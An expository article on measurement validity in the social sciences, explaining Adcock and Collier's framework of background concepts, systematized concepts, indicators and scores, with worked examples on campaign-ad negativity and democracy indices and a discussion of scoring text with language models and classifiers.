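# Measurement validity in the social sciences: the Adcock and Collier framework and its use with machine-learning measures

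## Concepts, indicators and scores: the four levels of measurement

Measurement validity is the degree to which researchers can interpret their scores in terms of the idea they set out to measure. The problem arises across the social sciences, as when political scientists rate how democratic countries are, psychologists rate anxiety, and communication researchers rate how negative election campaigns are. Careful arithmetic cannot show whether the resulting numbers measure the intended idea or something else. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided the path from idea to number into four levels, so that a researcher who distrusts a score can work out where the problem lies.

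Ideas of this kind are called constructs, or latent constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so researchers infer them from things they can observe. NCRM's *What am I measuring here* (2023), a conversation held for the National Centre for Research Methods in Britain, gives attitudes, knowledge and health perceptions as examples, all of them broader than the questions researchers ask about them. A survey researcher studying attitudes to immigration sees only ticks on a form. A tape measure settles most disputes about height, but there is no equivalent for a construct, so the researcher has to argue that the ticks mean what she thinks they mean.

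### The levels and the work between them

The top level is the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. For democracy, that range includes contested elections, civil rights and, for some people, economic equality. The second level is the systematized concept, the specific meaning that a researcher adopts from this range, usually as an explicit definition. The third level consists of indicators, also called measures. An indicator is any systematic procedure for scoring or classifying cases, from a single survey question to an index built from dozens of them. The bottom level consists of scores, the numbers or categories that an indicator assigns to individual cases. A historian who classifies a regime as a democracy has scored it, just as a statistician has who gives it 7 out of 10.

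Adcock and Collier attach a task to each step down and another to each step back up.

| Between | Going down | Going up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background concept and systematized concept | Conceptualisation: settling on one formulation in light of the research goals | Revisiting the background concept: reopening the wider question of meaning |
| Systematized concept and indicators | Operationalisation: devising a scoring procedure from the definition | Modifying the systematized concept: adjusting or rewriting the definition |
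| Indicators and scores | Scoring cases: applying the procedure | Refining indicators: changing or replacing the procedure |

Adcock and Collier use "measurement" only for the relations among the lower three levels, and they judge scores only against the systematized concept. They therefore do not treat an argument over which meaning of democracy is right as one about measurement, though it may matter a great deal.

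### One advertisement, down and back up

On 7 September 1964 NBC broadcast a campaign advertisement for President Lyndon Johnson in which nobody mentions his Republican opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater. In the transcript in the Museum of the Moving Image's *Peace Little Girl (Daisy)*, a small girl counts as she picks the petals off a flower. A man's voice then counts down from ten, and a nuclear bomb explodes. Johnson says in voice-over that people must love each other or die, and a narrator asks viewers to vote for him.

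Suppose a researcher wants to know how negative the 1964 campaign was, and this ad is one of her cases. "Negative" can mean that an ad criticises someone, or that it is unfair, nasty or frightening. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Annenberg Survey* describes a study in which American voters distinguished ads that contain attacks from ads they saw as "negative" or bad, and civil ads from inflammatory ones. Academics tend to mean less by the word, so the public can misunderstand their findings. According to *Rethinking the Concept of Negativity*, when political scientists report that most ads in an election are negative, citizens hear that most of them are harmful or bad.

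The researcher settles on one meaning: negativity is criticism of an opposing candidate. Fairness and nastiness drop out. That is conceptualisation.

She now needs a procedure and borrows one from *GOP Candidates More Negative than Democrats* (2018), published by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising on American television from Wesleyan University. For this analysis, the project set an ad's tone by which candidates it featured, ignoring the "paid for by" disclaimer. An ad about the favoured candidate alone counted as positive, an ad that mentioned both candidates as contrast, and an ad devoted to attacking the opponent as negative. Such a rule is attractive because coders hardly have to guess at anyone's intentions and can apply it to large numbers of ads. The project classified 216,519 airings in US Senate races between 4 September and 1 October 2018 and found half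 of them negative.

The 1964 ad would score "positive" under this rule because Johnson speaks and the narrator names him, while Goldwater neither appears nor is mentioned. This example is hypothetical, since the project described the 2018 campaign.

This is hard to accept, because both sides understood the ad as a move against Goldwater. The Republican National Committee complained at the time that it implied Goldwater was "a reckless man" and Johnson "a careful man". Six days after the broadcast, Johnson's aide Bill Moyers wrote to him that the ad was meant to put Goldwater "on the defensive before the campaign is old".

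The coder made no mistake here, and better training would not have changed the answer, so the researcher might start by refining the indicator. A codebook is the written instructions that a human or a model follows to score cases, and Fowler, Franz and colleagues (2025), in *Political Advertising in 2022*, published the one for a later Wesleyan dataset. Its coders judged whether an ad's primary purpose was to promote a candidate, attack one or contrast the two. Someone who knew the 1964 race would probably answer "attack", though the committee read the ad as setting a reckless man against a careful one, which points towards "contrast". The new question avoids the absurd score but requires a judgement call. When the project compared its coders' answers on 1,550 ads, they agreed on tone 89.9 percent of the time and on whether an ad named the opponent 94.7 percent of the time. Lower agreement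 is what one would expect on the question that requires more judgement, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because coders also have more ways to disagree when they choose among three kinds of tone.

Writing the new instruction also shows that the definition leaves unclear whether "criticism of an opposing candidate" includes criticism that the viewer has to supply. Tony Schwartz, who created the ad, called it "the first Rorschach test on the American public", and it worked because many viewers already feared that Goldwater would start a nuclear war. The researcher can amend her definition to read "criticism, stated or implied", which changes the systematized concept. She could instead restrict it to explicit criticism, perhaps because she studies what candidates are willing to say aloud. Then the ad falls outside her concept, and the rule was right not to code it as negative.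 The Wesleyan staff made a similar decision in 2018, when they counted an ad as positive if it boasted of a candidate's opposition to President Trump without mentioning the candidate's own opponent. That rule is sensible if negativity means attacking one's opponent in the race, but not if it means hostility to any politician.

Because of the ad, she might have to return to the background concept. Dean Burch, the Republican chairman, objected to a "horror-type commercial", and arguably the ad was distinctive more for its fright than for its criticism. If her theory is about frightened voters, she chose the wrong meaning of negativity at the start and would do better to study fear appeals as a separate concept. Coders for the 2022 data recorded fear appeals separately from tone.

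One odd score is therefore compatible with several repairs at different levels, or with none, and the score alone doesn't show which is right. A single ad is also little reason to rebuild a measure. The 2018 figures count airings, and the 1964 ad ran only once as a paid spot, so misscoring it would barely change a tally of that kind. The greater concern is the whole class of ads that attack by implication, because the rule would bias all their scores in the same direction.

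### Where the framework came from

In the late 1990s the methodological debate in American political science centred on one book, *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba. They argued that all social research shares an "essential logic", that writers on quantitative methods had stated it best, and that qualitative researchers, who typically study a few cases in depth, particularly needed it. Looking back in 2026, Adcock describes the 2001 article as part of a response to that book. Those who responded preferred to talk of "shared standards", and they expected quantitative researchers to learn from qualitative ones as much as the reverse.

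Collier's interest in concepts predated the article. In the introduction to *Working with Concepts* (2026), a collection that reprints it, he recalls defending his doctoral dissertation in 1970. The dissertation relied on a contrast between squatter settlements and slums in Lima. One examiner was not convinced that he had defined the difference clearly and asked, "Mr. Collier, can't you be analytic?"

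The article addressed four problems. Quantitative and qualitative scholars distrusted each other's measurements, and nearly everything written about validity concerned quantitative measurement. Scholars also confused two kinds of dispute. Someone who thinks a country's democracy score is too high may be objecting to the scoring or to the definition of democracy, and the two objections call for different arguments. Finally, a measure that works in one country or period can fail in another.

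The last problem was inconsistent vocabulary. Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to "validity", among them "common-sense", "curricular", "postdictive" and "trait". Scholars disagreed about even the familiar labels. One validation study treated "convergent" validation as evidence for "construct" validation, while another, published a year later, treated them as separate types. Adcock and Collier proposed keeping "validity" for the overall question and calling the ways of checking it types of *validation*.

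Adcock has since narrowed the claim, made in the article's subtitle, to offer a standard for both qualitative and quantitative research. Interpretive researchers study how people make sense of their own actions. They are often classed as qualitative, but they generally do not see themselves as measuring anything. Adcock now thinks the standard does not apply to them and wishes the article had said so.

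### Scoring with a language model

The four levels do not require a human coder. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, so it can produce answers to questions. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. To score campaign ads with a language model, a researcher typically gives it a prompt containing the codebook's definitions and answer options and the transcript of an ad, then records the category it returns. The model and its prompt together make up an indicator, just as a coder and a codebook do, and the researcher still has to supply the background concept and the systematized concept.

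The material in a prompt matters as much as the instructions. In 2025 the Wesleyan Media Project began adding machine-made transcripts to its public data. A model given such a transcript of the 1964 ad would receive some counting, Johnson's plea and a request to vote for him, but not the mushroom cloud. Simpler counts have the same limit. In 2026 the project reported that 55 percent of broadcast airings in House and Senate races since the start of 2025 had mentioned Trump. It warned that the figure missed references that appeared only as images, because it came from transcripts.

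Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a methods lecture for economists, note that AI can also make it easier to generate alternative indicators of one concept. But a better model does not necessarily produce a better measure. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, ran simulations in which mistakes at the conceptual stage biased the later findings, and neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction afterwards was enough to remove the bias.

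To check a model, researchers usually have people score some of the same cases. These scores are the human reference ratings. When the scores are numbers, researchers often summarize how well the two sets match with the correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 (one set falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a perfectly straight line). In an invented example, a panel of people and a model each rate five ads for negativity from 0 to 10, and both sets of ratings average 3.

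| Ad | Human rating | Model score | Human minus 3 | Model minus 3 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to 8. Squaring the human deviations and adding them gives 10, and the model's deviations also give 10. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of those two totals multiplied together:

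*r* = 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8

The model swaps two neighbouring pairs but ranks the ads in roughly the same order as the panel does. Adding four points to every model score raises the model's average from 3 to 7, so it now rates the ads as far more negative than the panel does. But each score is still the same distance from the model's average, so *r* is still 0.8. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't detect a constant error.

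Even a close match with human ratings in both level and order would not show that a model measures the construct. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that a model that codes text as a human annotator would is a reliable coder, but may base its codes on something that merely tends to accompany the construct. For example, a model that in effect scored ads on how ominous their wording was would track human ratings of negativity quite well as long as most attack ads sounded ominous, but it would score a cheerful attack ad incorrectly.

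## Choosing a definition: background and systematized concepts

A researcher can call a score wrong only if she has said what it should measure. That takes no effort for a concept like a triangle, because mathematicians agree on its definition. But people disagree widely about how to define democracy, and many of the other concepts that social scientists study are also contested.

### Why some words stay in dispute

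In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a group of "essentially contested concepts", including democracy and social justice, which "inevitably involve endless disputes about their proper uses". A few of his seven conditions for such concepts explain most of these disputes. The word is a term of praise, so each side wants it for its own cause. The thing praised has several parts, and people can weigh them differently without contradicting themselves. For democracy, Gallie named majority rule, the equal right of all citizens to reach positions of leadership, and their continuous participation in political life. One person can therefore call a country with orderly elections but little participation highly democratic while another calls it barely democratic, and neither is misusing the word. The meaning also stays open, because people raise or lower their democratic expectations as circumstances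 change.

Gallie wrote about terms of praise, but later commentators added that terms of blame can be contested in the same way. For example, candidates accuse each other of "negative" campaigning, and each has a reason to prefer a definition that covers the other side's ads.

Some critics thought that Gallie's view led to relativism. Barry Clarke objected that one person's eccentric use of a contested word would then be as valid as anyone else's. This worry is less serious for a researcher who only needs one meaning to stay fixed for the length of a study than for someone who hopes to find the true meaning of democracy. The political theorist Michael Freeden calls it "decontestation" when a contested word acquires a stable meaning within a particular framework. A systematized concept is a small, deliberate case of decontestation, since readers know what "democracy" means in the study even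 though the wider argument over it continues.

### Concepts and theories depend on each other

A researcher might choose the definition that suits her theory, but she needs concepts to state a theory. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this the paradox of conceptualisation in 1964. Good theories require proper concepts, but "we need a good theory to arrive at the proper concepts". Kaplan thought that researchers get around this problem by approximation, using a rough concept to form a rough theory, which then helps them improve the concept, and so on.

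In an invented example, a researcher believes that negative ads keep people from voting, and she counts every ad that criticises an opponent. She finds that turnout falls where ads are insulting but holds steady where they politely criticise an opponent's record. This gives her a better theory, that insults keep people from voting, which requires a different concept from the one she began with. *Concepts in Context* (2024) argues similarly that any concept has many possible defining attributes, and that the theory in which it appears can help researchers choose among them.

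Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, denied that every concept has a single best meaning and argued that a scholar's choice of definition should depend partly on what she plans to do with the concept. They applied this argument to the question of whether to sort countries into democracies and nondemocracies or to grade them. A yes-or-no definition suits someone who studies transitions to democracy as events, because she cannot date a transition without a line that the country crosses. The same definition may lose information for someone who studies whether democracy makes countries less likely to start wars. In work by Zachary Elkins that Collier and Adcock cite, a graded measure revealed gradual effects on the initiation of war that a dichotomy would have hidden. Even the researcher interested in transitions may do better with two or three successive thresholds if democracy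 arrived slowly in her countries.

### Three traps

In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier warned of three mistakes that researchers make at this stage.

Researchers can choose how to define a concept, but only within limits. At any given time, the scholars in a field associate a fairly stable range of meanings with a concept, and a researcher who goes outside it risks being dismissed or misunderstood. If she defined democracy as a high rate of newspaper readership, for example, her readers would not know how to interpret her results. The range shifts over the years as old meanings fall out of use and new ones appear.

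The opposite mistake is to claim that the concept itself determines the choice. Both sides of the dispute over grading democracy have made this claim. Kenneth Bollen and Robert Jackman wrote that "democracy is always a matter of degree". Adam Przeworski and his collaborators replied that regimes "cannot be half-democratic". Giovanni Sartori held that political systems are "bounded wholes", so that a country either has a democratic system or does not. Collier and Adcock thought that nobody could settle the dispute on these terms. Bollen had defined democracy as "the extent to which" the power of elites is minimised, which already makes it a matter of degree. His definition gives him a good reason to use a graded measure, but it gives Przeworski no reason to adopt the definition.

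The last mistake is to stop at a one-sentence definition. Adcock and Collier took their standard from Lorrie Shepard, who works on educational testing. She asked for an internal model, which sets out the concept's dimensions and how they are related, and an external model, which relates the concept to others. Their example is Bollen's account of political democracy. He distinguished political rights from political liberties within the concept, and separated the concept from stability and from social or economic democracy, so stability does not make a country more democratic under his definition.

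The internal model must specify how a concept's attributes are related, as well as what they are. *Conceptualization and Measurement* observes that debates about democracy since the 1940s have concerned both questions. Suppose a country scores 10 out of 10 for its elections and 0 for its civil liberties. Its overall score might reasonably be 5 if either attribute can make up for the other, but it would be 0 if both are necessary. Two researchers who both define democracy as "free elections and civil liberties" could therefore defend different scores.

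Researchers who work out a concept's internal model sometimes find that they are dealing with several concepts. Scholars have treated majority rule and minority rights as parts of a single concept of democracy, as separate dimensions, and as the basis for distinct types of democracy.

### Negativity and emotional intensity

Researchers now ask language models to score texts for negativity, which can mean at least three things: an attack on an opponent, an unfavourable tone about anything, or incivility, which includes insults and contempt. The invented campaign texts below illustrate the differences.

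| Text | Attack on opponent | Unfavourable tone | Incivility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. "My opponent voted against the school budget three times. I will vote for it, and our schools will thrive." | Clear | Mixed | None |
| B. "The mills have closed, our children are moving away, and next winter will be harder." | None | Strong | None |
| C. "We are winning, it feels wonderful, and those clowns in the press can shut up." | None | Mixed | Strong |

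Each definition ranks a different text highest. If a researcher asks a model only how negative each text is from 0 to 10, she will get three scores, but she has left the choice of definition to the model. She can make that choice herself by putting a definition in the prompt, but this works only if the model follows it, and models do not always do so.

A one-sentence definition in the prompt will probably not be enough. If she chooses attacks on an opponent, she has to decide for the internal model whether attacks on a candidate's record and on his character are separate dimensions, and whether an attack on his party counts. For the external model, she should say that an attack can be civil or uncivil, and accurate or false, so that neither rudeness nor dishonesty raises a score by itself.

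Emotional intensity causes a different confusion. Psychologists commonly describe feelings along two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence is how positive or negative an expressed feeling is, and arousal is how intense it is. Emotional intensity here means arousal. Anger and elation are both high in arousal, though anger is negative and elation is positive. The scores below are invented, with valence running from −5 to 5 and arousal from 0 to 10.

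| Text | Valence | Arousal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D. "We won! I'm shaking, I can't stop screaming!" | 4 | 9 |
| E. "I have everything I want, and I am at peace." | 4 | 1 |
| F. "They robbed us, and I won't stand for it one more minute!" | −4 | 9 |
| G. "I miss him, and most days I see no reason to get up." | −4 | 1 |

Valence averages 0 and arousal averages 5. Multiplying each text's differences from the two averages gives 16, −16, −16 and 16, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0. In this set, a researcher can't predict how intense a text is from how positive it is.

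Many collections of text are less balanced. If a researcher's speeches were all like E or F, either serene or furious, valence and arousal would correlate at −1. A model that scored only how unpleasant the feeling was would look like a perfect measure of intensity. The mistake would show up when someone used the model on other speeches and it scored victory speeches as calm or eulogies as heated. With a definition such as "how intense the feeling is, whether positive or negative," the researcher at least knows to look for such cases before she trusts the scores.

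The external model also has to exclude related concepts other than valence, such as strength of opinion. "I reject this amendment in every particular" expresses a firm opinion without much arousal. A flat report of a massacre can distress readers even though the writer expresses no feeling, so the researcher must decide whether she is measuring the emotion in the text or the text's effect on its audience. If speakers convey much of their intensity through their voices and she has only transcripts, she may have to restrict her concept to intensity expressed in words.

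### A friendly amendment

Researchers rarely foresee every case, so they need to revise some definitions after scoring has begun. Adcock and Collier call a change a "friendly amendment" if it makes a definition better capture its underlying idea. Their example is the procedural minimum definition of democracy. In Collier and Levitsky's version, a democracy has fully contested elections with full suffrage and no massive fraud, and effective guarantees of civil liberties such as freedom of speech, assembly and association.

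In several Central and South American countries, voters chose civilian governments in free or relatively free elections, but the armed forces kept control of what scholars called "reserved domains", policy areas in which the elected government had little authority. The definition did not mention military control, so an indicator that followed it faithfully could give such a country a high score, even though calling the country a democracy seemed wrong. Some scholars therefore added the condition that elected governments must have effective power to govern, and called the result the expanded procedural minimum.

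The amendment is friendly because anyone who accepted the old definition had a reason to accept the new one. People care whether elections are free because elections are supposed to decide who governs, and they do not decide that if generals overrule the winners. Requiring a democracy to redistribute land would not be a friendly amendment, because the arguments for it, though they may be good, do not follow from the idea of choosing a government by a fair procedure. Scholars who accepted the amendment could still disagree about individual countries, since they had to judge how much military power was too much.

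### Judging a score against the stated definition

Before 2000, Mexico held regular elections, but one party had kept the presidency for about seven decades. That party lost the 2000 presidential election and handed over power. Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher asking whether an indicator of democracy should give pre-2000 Mexico 5 out of 10, a question they think is incomplete.

1. A score means nothing until someone interprets it. Mexico's 5 is a claim that the country had a certain amount of something.
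2. The background concept of democracy contains competing meanings, and Mexico may deserve a different score under each.
3. The question whether 5 is correct therefore has no single answer until someone fixes the meaning.
4. The systematized concept is the meaning that the researcher fixed, and her indicator is an attempt to capture it.

Hence their rule that critics should judge the 5 against the systematized concept and argue about that concept separately.

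The rival definitions of democracy show why the second premise is plausible. Przeworski and his collaborators required that incumbents leave office after a reasonable interval. A researcher who followed this rule would presumably class Mexico as a nondemocracy, even if officials counted the votes honestly. A score of 5 could be about right for a researcher who grades how open the competition for office is. If a critic objects that the opposition never won, he may mean that her coders missed signs of unfair competition. That is a question about her measurement, and she should go back to the evidence. But he may instead mean that a country without turnover cannot be a democracy, and better evidence about Mexican elections will not settle that disagreement over the definition.

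The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because a critic who needs a fixed meaning could choose his own and judge the 5 against that. The case for using the researcher's definition is mainly practical. She built the indicator to capture that definition, so she can use any mismatch between the two to work out what to repair. If the critic prefers another meaning, he can say so and give his reasons, without presenting a disagreement about politics as a discovery about her data.

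In the 1940s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a procedure for choosing leaders. His influential definition deliberately left out the results of policy, which had been central to what he called the classical theory. Later critics wanted to bring social and economic outcomes back in. Terrible poverty in a country that scores high on a Schumpeterian index is not evidence of measurement error, though a critic who points to it may be right that the definition leaves out what matters most about democracy.

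Other arguments for a narrow definition depend on the research question. Adcock and Collier mention the view that a researcher who asks whether democracy affects equality must keep equality out of the definition of democracy. Four invented countries illustrate the problem. The index in the last column is the average of the other two scores.

| Country | Fair elections | Economic equality | "Democracy" index |
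| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| S | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The correlation between elections and equality is 0 here. For the index and equality, the products of the deviations add up to 50, the squared deviations of the index to 50 and those of equality to 100. The correlation is 50 / √(50 × 100), or about 0.71. A researcher might report that democratic countries are much more equal, when she has found only that equality correlates with an average that includes it. A philosopher who thinks that a very unequal society cannot be fully democratic could accept this arithmetic and keep her broader definition, but she couldn't use it to study whether democratic countries are more equal.

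### Can a researcher define failure away?

If scores are judged only against the researcher's own definition, she could seemingly defend any indicator by changing the definition. Her rule missed the 1964 ad, for example, because nobody in it mentioned Goldwater. She could reply that by "negativity" she meant only criticism that names its target, which would make her indicator valid again. After enough such revisions, she would be defining negativity as whatever her procedure counts.

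The limited range of accepted meanings that Adcock and Collier describe partly constrains how a researcher can define a concept. If she narrows the word too far, other scholars will stop taking her seriously, but only if they notice. Papers tend to present findings about "negativity" or "democracy" in their titles and define the term later, where a hurried reader may miss the definition.

Narrowing a definition also narrows every conclusion that relies on it. Suppose a researcher argues that negative ads frighten voters, then responds to a faulty measure by redefining negative ads as ads that name an opponent. She now has evidence only about ads that name opponents, and her argument has a gap until she explains why naming an opponent would frighten anyone.

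It is usually easy to tell an evasion from a friendly amendment. When scholars added effective power to govern to their definition of democracy, their existing indicators became less adequate and needed changing, because they ignored the military. The researcher in the example changed her definition so that she could keep her indicator. Such a change is only a warning sign, because a narrower definition is sometimes better. A researcher interested only in open attacks would have had a reason to exclude implied ones even if the indicator had never failed. Adcock and Collier say that researchers should treat the interpretation of scores as a falsifiable claim. It seems to follow that a researcher who rewrites a definition after seeing the scores should test the new version on cases that did not prompt the change.

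Part of the objection survives. The framework allows a perfectly valid measure of a concept that nobody should care about, and "valid" is therefore weaker praise than it sounds. There is also a danger that once researchers place the choice of concept outside measurement validity, they will neglect it. Saylor (2013), in *Concepts, Measures, and Measuring Well*, complained that the conventional advice on validation already pays surprisingly little attention to conceptual meaning and concentrates on measurement error and predictive correlations. Adcock and Collier do tell researchers to defend their definitions, but a researcher who reads only the chapter on validation techniques could easily miss that. (Whether the social consequences of a measure also belong to its validity is a separate dispute.)

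### Whose meaning counts?

Interpretive researchers object to a researcher choosing a concept's meaning at all, because the people she studies have meanings of their own.

In *Concept Formation in Political Science* (2008), Mark Bevir and Asaf Kedar made a philosophical case against naturalism, the assumption that studying human life is not essentially different from studying natural phenomena. Voters, unlike rocks, have their own views about what they are doing. Bevir and Kedar criticised the way Sartori and Collier formed concepts, and said that the 1999 article on dichotomies "neglects the fact that objects of social inquiry have accounts of themselves". In a 2016 guide to interpretive work on concepts, Frederic Schaffer classed both the 1999 and the 2001 article as "positivist reconstruction". He called this approach one-sided because it favours the meanings that matter to the researcher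 and ignores those that matter to the people involved.

Schaffer's *Democracy in Translation* reports fieldwork in Senegal, where Wolof speakers use the word *demokaraasi*. Schaffer found that their ideas of it often reflect concerns about collective security. Many Senegalese saw voting less as a way to choose leaders than as a way to strengthen community ties that they might need in a crisis.

Suppose a survey asks people in Senegal whether they support *demokaraasi*, and a researcher codes each "yes" as support for competitive elections. Her systematized concept is clear and she may have applied it consistently, but the respondents understood the word differently. Adcock and Collier can count this as a failure of measurement, because the scores do not capture her concept, and that is a point in their framework's favour. Schaffer's objection goes further. Fixing the translation would give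 her a better measure of support for elections, but she might still never learn why Senegalese people vote. Adcock and Collier expect her to choose from the meanings that scholars in her field recognise, so she could follow their advice carefully without asking a single voter what the word means.

How much voters' own understanding of democracy matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. She can apply her own definition to find out whether opposition parties can win seats in Senegal, whatever voters understand by *demokaraasi*. But if she wants to say what Senegalese voters value, she needs to use their meaning.

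Adcock's reply to both criticisms is partly a defence. He found Bevir and Kedar's charge frustrating, because the 1999 article had said that a scholar's treatment of democracy "may need to reflect the viewpoint of the individuals who are being studied". He also rejects their position that social scientists should never define a concept by features its cases share, because it imposes one rule on everyone. He would rather let scholars judge which of their concepts have a common core. He adds that interpretive researchers sometimes identify such cores themselves, as when Peregrine Schwartz-Shea describes their work as "researchers' interpretations of actors' interpretations".

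Adcock replies that Schaffer is himself one-sided, because he paid little attention to how the scholars he was studying understood themselves. Schaffer grouped Sartori, Collier and Gary Goertz together as positivists, although none of them uses the label for himself, and Goertz's view that concepts should capture what things really are conflicts with the pragmatism of Collier and Adcock. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't show that political scientists pay any more attention to how the people they study, such as Senegalese voters, understand themselves.

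Adcock concedes that the 2001 standard does not cover interpretive research. Bevir and Kedar's criticism led him to notice that the two articles had used "qualitative" differently. In 1999 the word covered both interpretive research and the close study of a few cases, but in 2001 it covered only the case studies. He had overlooked the change because both articles divided research into qualitative and quantitative. He now prefers three groups: variation-based research (which compares variables), case-based research, and interpretive research. He thinks that holding interpretive scholars to a standard of measurement would misrepresent what they do, so he suggests changing the 2001 subtitle to "a shared standard for variation- and case-based research".

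Adcock's new boundary between kinds of research is sensible, but Schaffer's problem occurs on both sides of it. An ethnographer who spends a year learning what *demokaraasi* means to a village no longer has to meet a standard designed for indexes. But a survey researcher who turns the same villagers' answers into numbers is certainly measuring, and she still has to decide, without guidance from the framework, whether to score the answers by her definition or theirs.

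## Turning a definition into scores, by hand and by machine

After defining democracy, a researcher still has to choose her evidence, grade it and combine the grades. A country that gets 9 out of 10 for elections and 1 out of 10 for civil liberties scores 5 if she averages the two grades and 1 if she takes the lower one.

The combining rule is therefore part of the indicator. In the terminology of *Measurement Validity*, the average and the minimum are two different indicators of one concept. *Conceptualization and Measurement* uses "indicator" only for a measure of a single property and calls a combination of several measures an index, because it treats designing a measure and combining measures as separate tasks. In either terminology, the researcher has to justify the rule by her definition.

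### Average, minimum or product

Munck and Verkuilen (2016), in *Trazendo de volta a mensuração*, describe a democracy index they built for a United Nations report on Latin America, following the advice in their 2002 review of existing indices. The index is the product of four components, each scored from 0 to 1: whether all adults may vote, whether the voting is clean, whether candidates and parties can run freely, and whether the winners of elections fill the main offices and serve out their terms.

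They multiply the components because they regard each one as necessary. Soviet-type regimes let every adult vote, but voters had no choice between candidates, and the elections did not fill the offices that held real power. Averaging the components would give such a regime a score above 0 because of its suffrage, while multiplying them gives it 0.

This argument rules out the average, but it doesn't favor the product over the minimum, which would also be 0. The two rules differ in milder cases. A country with 0.9 on every component scores 0.9 by the minimum and 0.66 by the product, and the idea of a necessary condition doesn't show which score is right. Munck and Verkuilen add the statistical reason that both rules spread countries out more than averaging does, so fewer countries score near the top.

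They also tried four rules on the same data. The mean score was 0.92 with the ordinary average, 0.91 with the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product), 0.84 with the minimum and 0.82 with the product. All four put the cases in nearly the same order. The choice of rule therefore hardly affects a claim that one country is more democratic than another, but it does affect a claim about how democratic Latin America is.

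Smaller conversions can matter just as much. Coders graded how clean elections were as 0, 1 or 2, where 1 meant significant irregularities such as intimidation of voters. Munck and Verkuilen thought a 1 was much closer to a 2 than to a 0, so they gave it 0.75. If they had placed it halfway, at 0.5, every country with that grade would have had a total score one third lower.

Averaging makes more sense when the components are symptoms of a single underlying condition. *Conceptualization and Measurement* calls this a reflective model. Its example is a modernisation index of nine measures, including televisions per person, newspaper circulation and life expectancy. The measures rise and fall together, so dropping one changes little. In a formative model, the components make up the concept, and dropping one changes what the index means. Many countries now have universal suffrage without much electoral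 competition, and many once had competition among a small electorate, so neither component can stand in for the other.

A researcher can't reliably tell the two models apart by checking whether her components move together. Munck and Verkuilen calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when components rise and fall together, and got 0.95 for 1960–1985 but 0.23 for 1990–2002. In the earlier period, authoritarian governments usually suppressed all the components at once. After 1990, every country in the data had full suffrage, so that component no longer varied. Someone with only the earlier data could have concluded that the components were interchangeable.

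### What the indicator is when a machine reads the text

The word list is the oldest common method for scoring text by machine. A researcher gives each word on the list a value, and a program adds up the values of the words it finds, often with extra rules for cases such as "not good". VADER, a widely used tool, rates sentiment this way on a scale from −1 to 1. The indicator consists of the list, the values and the rules, so anyone can inspect it and reproduce the scores. But a list of gloomy words would probably give a score of zero to "The mills have closed and our children are moving away", because no word in it is gloomy by itself.

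A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled. It adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, then scores new texts. The labels are part of this indicator, and they can give the scores an unexpected meaning. In one public collection of comments from news sites, up to ten people judged how toxic each comment was, and its score is the share who called it "toxic" or "very toxic". A classifier trained on these scores predicts what share of people would call a comment toxic, so it could score a comment that everyone finds slightly toxic above one that half the readers find vile.

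With a prompted language model, the indicator includes the prompt, the exact version of the model, the response scale, and the rule that turns the output into a number. A researcher who reports only that she "used a language model to rate negativity" has not identified her indicator. If the company that runs the model updates or withdraws it, she loses the indicator even though she still has the prompt.

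The response scale looks like the least important of these parts. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied it while holding the rest of the prompt fixed. Five recent models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Some allowed decimals, and some included negative numbers. To compare the results, Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1:

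converted score = (score − lowest point) / (highest point − lowest point)

Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's converted score by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about a fifth of the texts into a different third of the range, for example from "moderately toxic" to "extremely toxic".

Toxicity was the least stable, with 29 to 40 percent of comments changing category, depending on which feature changed. Political leaning and sentiment have two opposite poles, but toxicity runs only from none to a lot, so it is unclear what a negative score would mean. The models appeared to use 0 for "not toxic" even on scales that went below it. In a hypothetical example, a model might score a mildly toxic comment 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, which converts to 0.4, but 2 on a scale from −5 to 5, which converts to (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.7. The second score would count the mild comment as extreme.

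People's ratings also depend on how a scale is numbered. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the verbal labels at the ends were the same. With language models, prompts with detailed scoring criteria were no more stable than short ones. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to check whether their findings hold on at least one other scale, and to use scales without negative numbers for concepts like toxicity.

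### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask for one. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with several alternatives. In this method, the prompt defines the concept, presents one text and asks for a whole number from 1 to 9. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the researcher records the most probable number. The scale stops at 9 because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, which would complicate the calculation.

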